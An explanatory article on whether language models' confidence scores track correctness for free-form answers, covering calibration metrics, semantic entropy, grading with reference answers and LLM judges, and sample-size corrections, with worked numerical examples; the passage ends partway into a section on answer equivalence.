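# Does a language model's confidence in an open-ended answer track whether the answer is correct?

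## Confidence, correctness and calibration for free-form answers

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. It nearly always answers a factual question, and wrong answers tend to read just like right ones. Researchers therefore try to attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. If these numbers were reliable, a clinic might send low-confidence answers to a doctor and accept the rest.

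Relying on confidence scores requires calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days that got a 70% forecast. Discrimination is a separate property. A score discriminates well if it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its absolute values. Measuring either property requires judging which answers are correct, which is already difficult for free-form answers.

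### Why free prose is hard to mark

Marking a multiple-choice test means comparing one letter with another. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) defines the general problem formally. Every question $Q$ has a set $\mathcal{A}_Q$ of correct answers, and marking a response $R$ means deciding whether $R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$. If the set has a single member, comparing strings is enough. When answers are written in ordinary language, the set is too large to list because the same fact can be worded in so many ways, so the marker has to judge the response by its meaning.

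Confidence is also more complicated for free-form answers. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that a multiple-choice question concentrates a model's uncertainty on one discrete choice, while a free response spreads it over a sequence of tokens.

Calibration measured on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free-form answers, because the options contain clues that a person typing a question into a chat window does not supply. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without ever showing it the question. It still reached 83% accuracy on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields about 10%.

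Comparing sampled answers as strings can understate how much they agree. Suppose we ask a model "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?" ten times, with random sampling so that the replies can differ. Six replies are "insulin", two are "It is insulin" and two are "glucagon". If we measure agreement as the share of replies in the largest matching group, it is 0.6 when we match strings. It rises to 0.8 when we match by meaning, because "It is insulin" then counts as the same answer as "insulin".

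"It is insulin" is a paraphrase of "insulin", so the two should count as the same answer. "Glucagon" is an error, since glucagon raises blood sugar. But if the question had been "Which hormone helps to regulate blood sugar?", glucagon would also be a correct answer. The same ten replies would then all be right, yet agreement in meaning would still be 0.8.

Agreement can fall short of 1 because the wording varies, because the question has several answers, or because some replies are wrong, and only errors are a reason to lower confidence. High agreement can also be misleading, since ten replies of "glucagon" to the original question would give an agreement of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of sampling methods, which miss the uncertainty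 when a gap in a model's knowledge makes it produce wrong answers consistently.

### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities come free with the answer, since the model has to compute them in order to write anything. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiply them together to score a whole answer $Y$ to a question $X$:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{|Y|} P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

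Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states, in words or as a number, when asked. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prompts the model with the question and the model's own full response, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides the score by 100.

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested it on models' own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming problems. They found that it was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, with values typically close to 0.5.

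Agreement among samples requires only that someone ask the question repeatedly and compare the replies. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) draws ten responses to a question and scores an answer by the fraction of them that agree with it. Writing $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the sampled answers, the confidence of an answer $s$ is the number of matches divided by $K$:

$$c(s) = \frac{\#\{k : s_k \equiv s\}}{K}$$

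In the hormone example, this formula gives "insulin" 0.8 and "glucagon" 0.2, provided that $\equiv$ means "has the same meaning as". Semantic entropy, which measures how sampled answers are spread across groups that share a meaning, also depends on this relation.

The four names are less precise than they seem. The product of token probabilities tends to shrink as tokens are added, because each factor is at most 1, so a long answer can get a low score even when its content is not in doubt. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* avoids this by taking the mean of the token probabilities. Neither formula accounts for paraphrase, because the model divides its probability between strings with the same meaning, such as "insulin" and "It is insulin", and each formula scores only one string. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model was asked to describe a person who had practised for months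 for a driving exam. It gave the correct answer "devoted" a probability of 0.04, but when they reworded the answer as "dedicated", the probability was 0.94.

P(True) is also calculated in different ways. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False", while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the raw probability of "True". If a model put 0.6 on "True", 0.2 on "False" and the rest on other tokens, its confidence would be 0.75 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "self-consistency" means choosing the majority answer among several and averaging the *verbalized* scores within that majority, without using the size of the majority to calculate confidence.

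Researchers disagree about which source of confidence scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects some of the conflicting results: Tian and colleagues (2023) found verbalized scores better calibrated than probabilities from sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than verbalized confidence. Its own experiments show that the source that appears best can change with the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same. Comparisons between sources therefore mean little without details of the prompt, formula and metric.

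In practice, the choice of method often depends on access and cost. Token probabilities and P(True) can be used only if the provider exposes the model's probabilities. Verbalized confidence and agreement need only text, but agreement requires more calls to the model, ten times as many in the hormone example.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

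$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 answers. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 80% of those are correct; forty have confidence 0.5, and 60% of those are correct. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.5| = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10$$

The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE uses absolute values so that these errors don't cancel. Without them, the result would be only 0.02, the difference between the average confidence over all 100 answers (0.74) and the overall accuracy (0.72). Errors can still cancel within a bin, which is one reason ECE depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

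For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence of a correct answer and $c^{-}$ that of an incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 100 answers contain 72 correct ones (48 at confidence 0.9 and 24 at 0.5) and 28 incorrect ones (12 at 0.9 and 16 at 0.5), which makes $72 \times 28 = 2016$ pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in $48 \times 16 = 768$ pairs, and 960 are ties, each counted as half. AUROC is therefore $(768 + 480)/2016$, or about 0.62. This is a weak ranking, which the ECE of 0.10 does not show.

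The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. When all answers in a bin share the same confidence, as they do here, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1 - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

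The first sum is a calibration penalty, and the second is small when the bins separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For the 100 answers, the sums are 0.010 and 0.192, respectively.

If every confidence is halved, so that 0.9 becomes 0.45 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does AUROC. But the gap in each bin grows to 0.35, and so does ECE. If all 100 answers instead get the same confidence of 0.72, the overall accuracy, ECE drops to zero, but confidence no longer ranks the answers.

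| Confidence for the same 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for sixty, 0.5 for forty | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Every value halved | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.72 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Abbasli and colleagues note that AUROC may be insensitive to calibration, and the halved row shows how much calibration can change without affecting it. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The informative confidence score in the top row and the useless one in the bottom row therefore have almost the same Brier score (0.2020 and 0.2016). A paper that reports only one of the three metrics doesn't give readers enough to judge both properties.

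### The early finding on question answering

Jiang and colleagues asked in 2020 whether the language models of the day were calibrated on question answering, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". They tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on questions with a list of candidate answers. For each candidate they computed the product of token probabilities, then divided by the sum over all candidates so that the values added up to 1. On a group of multiple-choice sets, T5 had an accuracy of 0.313 and an ECE of 0.231, BART 0.295 and 0.225, and the large version of GPT-2 0.272 and 0.244. (Their ECE covers every candidate answer, including those that the model did not choose, so it is not quite comparable with later figures that cover only the answer given.)

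Further training on question answering helped, though unevenly. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained this way, reached an accuracy of 0.769 and an ECE of 0.095 on the same sets, but an accuracy of 0.437 and an ECE of 0.222 on a harder collection. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it assigned nearly all of the probability to respiration and none to photosynthesis, the correct answer.

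A simple method, temperature scaling, corrected part of the fault. It divides the logarithms of the candidates' probabilities by a constant, fitted on separate data, before turning them back into probabilities. On the harder collection, it cut the ECE of a further-trained UnifiedQA from 0.144 to 0.075 and left accuracy at 0.431. Like the halving trick, it changes the values but never the order of the candidates for a question, so it cannot correct the model's answer when a wrong candidate ranks first.

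These models are tiny by present standards, but newer models are miscalibrated too. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which modern models are often systematically overconfident, and adds that training by reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes a fine-tuning method, CalibSFT, that lowered the ECE of the majority-vote confidence from about 0.18 to 0.10 on data of the kind used in training. On other data, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18, which still leaves an average gap of 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

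Jiang and colleagues did not measure calibration on free-form answers. They considered datasets with such answers but dropped them, explaining in a footnote that paraphrases of a correct answer are also correct and that they found the outputs hard to evaluate.

### TriviaQA, BioASQ and the question of who marks

Two sets of questions recur in the later work on free-form answers, and both deal with paraphrase by listing accepted answers in advance.

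Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites for *TriviaQA*. One question is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?", and its answer is Jack Higgins. They built the dataset to test reading comprehension and supplied evidence documents for each question, but the questions make sense on their own because trivia enthusiasts wrote them without looking at any document. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For such answers, the reference answer (the answer or list of accepted answers that a dataset supplies for grading) includes Wikipedia's aliases for the same thing. Aliases matter because a correct reply may share no words with the original answer. For example, a model that replied "Harry Patterson" to the question above would be right, since Jack Higgins is his pen name.

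Such lists omit some valid answers and include some wrong ones. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 of their best system's answers that were marked wrong. They found that 3 were valid answers missing from the key, and for another 3 the key itself was wrong. A further 12 were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". The system dated from 2017 and had an accuracy of about 40%. A stronger model makes fewer real errors, so the same faults in the key would account for a larger share of its answers marked wrong.

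BioASQ is an annual competition in biomedical question answering. Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023), in *BioASQ-QA*, describe how working specialists write questions that arise in their own work, search the literature and compose the reference answers from what they find. Studies of confidence that need short answers can use the factoid questions, which ask for one entity, such as a disease, drug or gene. An example is "Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?" The specialists avoid controversial questions and supply as many synonyms of each answer as they can. For this question a marker would want at least "Epstein–Barr virus", "EBV" and "human herpesvirus 4". Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, count 1,766 factoid questions among 6,009.

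Synonyms make answers harder to grade in biomedicine than in trivia. *Sequence tagging for biomedical extractive question answering* reports a hand count of 100 biomedical questions, in which factoid questions often had alternative valid answers, mostly synonyms or abbreviations of the original one. In the 2026 competition, the best systems answered the yes/no questions perfectly when they had the experts' source material. On factoid questions their mean reciprocal rank (1 if the correct answer heads a system's list, one half if it comes second, and so on, averaged over questions) was between 0.400 and 0.588. Factoid questions are harder than yes/no ones, but some of the gap may come from synonyms missing from the lists of accepted answers. Nentidis and colleagues call the results preliminary because the experts have yet to read the systems' answers and add any such synonyms.

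For this reason, LLM judges have largely replaced string comparison. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference, or whether two answers are equivalent. Cui and colleagues, who use both TriviaQA and BioASQ, count a response as correct if an LLM judge accepts it or if it scores above 0.5 on BLEURT, a trained measure of text similarity.

Judges are much more accurate when they see the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check, using Scott's $\pi$, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 when it judged responses without a reference and 0.98 when it only had to match them to one. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. However, mathematical answers are among the easiest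 to match, and a reference that omits valid synonyms can lead a judge to reject correct answers.

Every $y_i$ in the calibration formulas comes from such a marker. If a judge rejects "EBV" because the reference has only "Epstein–Barr virus", the ECE counts a correct answer at confidence 0.9 as an error, and the model looks overconfident on a question it got right.

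## Semantic entropy: grouping sampled answers by meaning

Once sampled answers are grouped by meaning, measuring agreement requires a rule for turning the groups into a number. The simplest rule is to take the share of answers in the largest group, but this ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Suppose six of ten answers are "insulin". The other four might all be "glucagon", or they might name four different hormones. Agreement is 0.6 in both cases, though the second looks much more like guessing.

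Entropy separates the two cases. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If six of ten sampled answers are "insulin" and four are "glucagon", the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the other four each name a different hormone instead, it is 1.23 nats.

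In the original hormone example, the three strings had shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for an entropy of about 0.95 nats. Counting "insulin" and "It is insulin" as one meaning leaves shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to about 0.50. The 0.45 difference is uncertainty about wording, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) called the entropy over meanings "semantic entropy" and developed a way to compute it without further training of the model.

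### From samples to entropy

We first sample several answers to the same question from the model (ten, in most experiments) and record each answer with the probability the model gave it.

Next, Kuhn and colleagues use an entailment model to find which answers share a meaning. This classifier takes two texts and labels the pair "entailment" if the second follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the first, and "neutral" otherwise. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. One direction would be too lenient, because "insulin" entails "a hormone from the pancreas", which also describes glucagon. They put the question in front of each answer because "insulin" alone is not a statement and so entails nothing.

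The procedure uses these verdicts to group the answers into meaning clusters. The first answer starts a cluster. The procedure then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and the answer joins the cluster that matches or starts a new one. In the hormone example, "It is insulin" joins "insulin", and "glucagon" starts a second cluster. Ten answers with different meanings would need 45 comparisons, but these take little compute because the entailment model is much smaller than the model that writes the answers. The entailment model's verdicts on equivalence were correct for 92.7% of 300 hand-labelled samples from TriviaQA.

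The last step adds up the probabilities of the strings $s$ in each cluster $c$ and takes the entropy over clusters, where $x$ is the question:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over strings is 0.94 and the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second string were "Rome" instead, both entropies would be 0.94.

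High semantic entropy means low confidence, but semantic entropy is not a probability. It can exceed 1, and no value of it corresponds to an 80% chance of being correct. Researchers can compute AUROC directly from the entropy because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. To compute ECE, they first have to convert the entropy into a number between 0 and 1. Kuhn and colleagues reported only AUROC. They argued that a Brier score would require adding up the probabilities of every possible wording of the correct answer, and nobody can list them all.

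### The 2023 experiment

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from 2022, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory after ten worked examples, and about 8,000 from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. The largest model answered 50.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of the CoQA questions correctly. The marking was lenient, accepting any answer with a Rouge-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, above 0.3.

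For each question, the researchers graded one answer, found by searching for a highly probable string, and sampled ten more to compute the entropy. The next-best measure was length-normalised entropy over strings, which divides the logarithm of each string's probability by its length so that long answers don't look uncertain just because they are long. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, against 0.802 for length-normalised entropy, and 0.767 against 0.753 on CoQA. The TriviaQA difference means that, out of 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, semantic entropy gave the correct answer the lower entropy in two or three more pairs.

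Semantic entropy's lead on TriviaQA did not depend on the lenient marker. When Kuhn and colleagues required an exact match with the reference, measured accuracy fell to 39.4%, but semantic entropy still led with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.808. On CoQA, exact matching shrank the lead to almost nothing (0.675 against 0.673), though it is a poor way to mark CoQA's longer and more varied answers. P(True) did far worse than semantic entropy on both sets. This is limited evidence against P(True), because Kadavath and colleagues had developed it on a larger model, with twice as many worked examples in the prompt.

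Much of the signal comes from the number of clusters. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into 1.89 clusters on average when the marked answer was correct and 3.89 when it was incorrect. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA the count did much worse (0.66 against 0.77) because most questions there produced only one or two clusters.

Semantic entropy's lead over string entropy widened as the number of samples increased, probably because more samples bring more paraphrases. In tests with up to 20 samples on CoQA, however, going beyond ten did not improve AUROC significantly. A temperature of 0.5, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, worked best on both datasets. The samples hardly differed at lower temperatures, and at much higher ones the model produced strings of words with no clear meaning to group. On CoQA, length-normalised string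 entropy did better than semantic entropy at those high temperatures.

### Confabulations, and a version that needs only counts

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, extended the method and included BioASQ among its test sets. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reuses much of that design and describes it. The 2024 study prompted instruction-tuned models to answer in a single brief but complete sentence. It calculated entropy from ten samples at temperature 1.0 and graded one sample at 0.1 as the model's best guess. GPT-3.5 could now make the entailment decisions, and an LLM judge replaced word overlap to grade answers.

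The 2024 version also changed how the entropy is calculated. Ten samples never include every string that a model could write, so their probabilities don't add up to 1. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues dealt with this by averaging $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters they found, which they described as an unbiased estimate. An average over the sampled answers would be unbiased, because common meanings would be counted more often, but an average over clusters gives every meaning the same weight. For two meanings with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the average over clusters is 0.92 nats, while the entropy is 0.50. The 2024 version instead divides each cluster's probability by the total for all the samples, so that the clusters add up to 1, and then applies the ordinary entropy formula.

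Farquhar and colleagues also considered a discrete variant for models whose provider returns only text. It replaces the probability of a cluster with the share of samples in it. If $n_c$ of the $n$ samples fall into cluster $c$, then

$$\mathrm{DSE}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\,\log\frac{n_c}{n}$$

The 0.50 for the hormone example came from this formula. Dropping the probabilities makes very little difference, presumably because answers are already sampled roughly in proportion to their probabilities. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) ran both versions with four models on five datasets, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.015 in all twenty combinations. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions assign nearly the same probabilities to clusters. The token probabilities helped mainly when the ten samples included a very rare meaning,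 because they reduced its weight in the estimate.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently outperformed token-based confidence measures in the *Nature* paper. Declining to answer when semantic entropy was high also raised accuracy on the remaining questions.

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only one kind of the "hallucinations" in their title, which they call confabulations: answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains why sampling should reveal them. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question tends to answer anyway, and because nothing fixes the content of that answer, it changes from one sample to the next. For example, a model with no information about blood sugar might answer "insulin", then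 "glucagon", then "cortisol", which would give it a high semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, where semantic entropy is zero.

### Why the gain looks larger on BioASQ

Raveendran and colleagues wanted to replace the entailment model with something simpler, but their baselines also let us compare entropy over strings with entropy over meanings on TriviaQA and BioASQ. They drew ten samples at temperature 1.0 from each of four models with about seven billion parameters. Two of these, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, had been further trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The other two were base models, trained only to continue text.

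| Model | Type | TriviaQA, strings | TriviaQA, meanings | BioASQ, strings | BioASQ, meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | tuned | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.678 | 0.842 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | tuned | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.655 | 0.831 |
| Llama-2-7B | base | 0.751 | 0.784 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| Gemma-7B | base | 0.744 | 0.767 | 0.825 | 0.869 |

*AUROC of entropy over strings and over meanings (semantic entropy). The reported uncertainty is about 0.02 to 0.03 on each value.*

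For Llama-2-7B-Chat, grouping by meaning adds 0.029 on TriviaQA and 0.164 on BioASQ. For the base version of the same model, on the same questions, it adds 0.033 on both datasets. The chat model's larger gain on BioASQ therefore can't be due only to biomedicine having more synonyms, such as "EBV" and "Epstein–Barr virus", which string entropy counts as different answers.

In the table, semantic entropy scores between 0.83 and 0.87 on BioASQ with every model, while string entropy scores about 0.82 with the base models and about 0.67 with the tuned ones. The large gain from semantic entropy therefore comes from a drop in string entropy's score, which occurs only when tuned models answer biomedical questions. The same tuned models show no such drop on TriviaQA.

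Answer length is a plausible cause, since long answers raise string entropy whether or not they are correct. A chat model may answer one biomedical question with just a name and the next with a sentence of explanation, while a base model is more likely to copy the short style of the five worked examples in its prompt. This explanation is a guess, since Raveendran and colleagues did not test it.

High scores may also be easier to achieve on BioASQ. One baseline is a classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, without comparing answers. With Falcon-7B-Instruct, its AUROC was 0.719 on TriviaQA but 0.829 on BioASQ, where it matched semantic entropy. If BioASQ's hard questions are recognisable as hard, part of a high AUROC there reflects the mix of questions.

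### Clusters from embeddings

Raveendran and colleagues propose turning each answer, together with its question, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A standard clustering algorithm, K-medoids, then groups the embeddings around representative answers. To choose the number of clusters, the method rejects any grouping with a cluster that is too spread out and looks for the point where further splitting stops improving the grouping. The entropy formula stays the same.

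This method had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its AUROC differed from that of ordinary semantic entropy by −0.014 to +0.023, which is about the size of the reported uncertainty. It also had an advantage because Raveendran and colleagues tuned two thresholds for each combination to maximise AUROC, which requires answers already marked as correct or incorrect. Ordinary semantic entropy needs no such labels. The results therefore support their more modest claim that embeddings can replace the entailment model with little loss.

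The method can separate answers that mean the same thing, because it puts all the answers in a single cluster only when their embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise it considers only two or more clusters. Eight replies of "insulin" and two of "It is insulin" would therefore fall into at least two clusters. An 8–2 split has an entropy of 0.50 nats when calculated from counts, although all ten replies have the same meaning.

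### A baseline on GPT-5.2

All these models are small or old. Abbasli and colleagues included a more recent closed model, GPT-5.2, and compared semantic entropy with verbalized confidence. They drew ten samples per question on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For verbalized confidence, they asked the model for one of seven phrases, which they converted to a number from 0 ("very low") to 1 ("very high").

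| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | Natural Questions AUROC | Natural Questions ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.624 | 0.328 | 0.603 | 0.263 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.648 | 0.342 |

Semantic entropy ranks answers slightly better on TriviaQA but is worse calibrated. On Natural Questions, it ranks answers worse but is better calibrated. Neither method does well. All four AUROCs are well below 0.767, the lowest score for semantic entropy in the previous table.

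The conversion from entropy to confidence may be partly to blame. Abbasli and colleagues define confidence as

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of clusters found among the samples for that question. Going by counts, the hormone example has $H = 0.50$ and $M = 2$, so its confidence is $1 - 0.50/0.69$, or 0.28, although eight of the ten answers agree. Nine answers against one would get 0.53. Because $M$ varies between questions, the conversion can even reverse the order of two questions. Seven matching answers and three stray ones, all different, have nearly twice the entropy of the 8–2 split (0.94 nats) but a higher confidence, 0.32. Dividing by $\log 10$, the largest value that ten samples allow, would preserve the order and give 0.78 and 0.59.

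The marking is also doubtful. Abbasli and colleagues judged correctness with exact matching and BLEU, a machine-translation measure of shared word sequences, and they acknowledge that BLEU penalises wordy answers. Their AUROC for semantic entropy on TriviaQA was only 0.542 with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, whereas Raveendran and colleagues measured 0.784 with its predecessor, Llama-2-7B. The marking and the conversion probably explain part of this drop, which is large for a newer model of similar size. The GPT-5.2 figures are weak evidence of how well or badly semantic entropy works on current models.

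### Meanings that ten samples miss

Even with perfect clusters and a perfect marker, ten samples would underestimate the entropy on average. Suppose a model has two equally likely answers to a question, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats, and we draw only two samples. They differ half the time, giving an estimate of 0.69, and agree the rest of the time, giving an estimate of zero. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. More samples reduce this bias but don't eliminate it.

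Rare meanings make the estimate worse, because a meaning that never appears in the samples adds nothing to it. McCabe and colleagues define the semantic alphabet size as the number of distinct meanings a model could give in reply to a question. In one case they consider, the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If there are five or more meanings, the rarest should appear less than once in ten samples on average.

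Ecologists meet the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. If many species appear only once in the catch, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate, which McCabe and colleagues borrow, makes this precise. With $k$ meanings among $n$ samples, $f_1$ of which occur exactly once, the estimated coverage $\hat{C}$ and alphabet size $|\hat{S}|$ are

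$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad |\hat{S}| = \frac{k}{\hat{C}} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and four others with probability 0.1 each, ten samples might contain the main answer six times, a second answer twice and two others once each, and miss the fifth. Then $k = 4$, $f_1 = 2$ and $\hat{C} = 0.8$, so the estimated alphabet size is $4/0.8 = 5$, the correct number. The estimate won't always be exact. $\hat{C}$ estimates the chance that the next sample has a meaning already seen, which equals the share of meanings seen only when all meanings are equally common.

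The formula also divides by zero when all the answers differ in meaning, and it makes no correction when no meaning occurs exactly once. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which uses the entailment model's probabilities for every pair of answers. This estimate can count two partly similar answers as between one and two meanings. Their hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone when all the answers differ in meaning.

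To correct the entropy, they multiply each cluster's share by the coverage, which sets aside some probability for unseen meanings. They then divide each term by the chance that a meaning of that frequency would appear in the sample at all. With $\tilde{p}_c = \hat{C}\,n_c/n$,

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\tilde{p}_c \log \tilde{p}_c}{1 - (1 - \tilde{p}_c)^n}$$

In the hybrid version, $\hat{C}$ is $k$ divided by the hybrid alphabet size. For the five-answer model, the true entropy is 1.23 nats. The plain count formula gives 1.09, and the correction with Good–Turing coverage gives 1.42, which is further from the true value in this example. The evidence for the correction comes from averages over many questions. McCabe and colleagues treated the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and measured the mean squared error of estimates from ten samples. On BioASQ, the plain formula's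 error was between 1.64 and 2.04 for five models, and the hybrid correction reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The hybrid correction had the smallest error for every model on all four datasets.

A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily separate correct from incorrect answers better, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The correction can change that ranking because it raises entropy most for questions with many one-off answers. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how well they separated correct from incorrect answers, pooling results across models and datasets. The corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, ahead of semantic entropy and its discrete variant, which both placed between seventh and eleventh. The hybrid alphabet size, which ignores how probability is spread over the meanings, did at least as well as the corrected entropy.

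In the same ranking, plain entropy over strings came third or fourth, well above semantic entropy. This conflicts with the results of Kuhn and colleagues and with those of Raveendran and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy beat string entropy in 18 of 20 combinations. It also counts against length as a general explanation for the BioASQ results, because McCabe and colleagues used tuned models that answered in full sentences, where differences in wording should hurt string entropy most. But their models were newer, and they asked every model for one brief sentence, which may have kept length and phrasing more uniform across samples. If so, the benefit of grouping by meaning depends on how much a model's wording varies when its answer stays the same.

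## Deciding whether two answers say the same thing

Semantic entropy usually relies on an entailment model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that this judgement is the weak part of the method and that researchers have mostly worked on the step after it.

### Comparison and summary

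Hoche and colleagues split every agreement score into two steps. The comparison $s$ takes each pair of sampled answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ to a question $x$ and rates how far they give the same answer. The summary $F$ turns the resulting matrix of ratings $S$ into a single uncertainty score $U$:

$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S)$$

For the answers "insulin", "It is insulin" and "glucagon", an ideal comparison would give

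$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The answers in this matrix form two clusters, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so their discrete semantic entropy is 0.64 nats. If the comparison wrongly gave "insulin" and "It is insulin" a rating of 0, there would be three clusters and the entropy would be 1.10 nats. The calculation uses only the ratings, so it can't correct the mistake.

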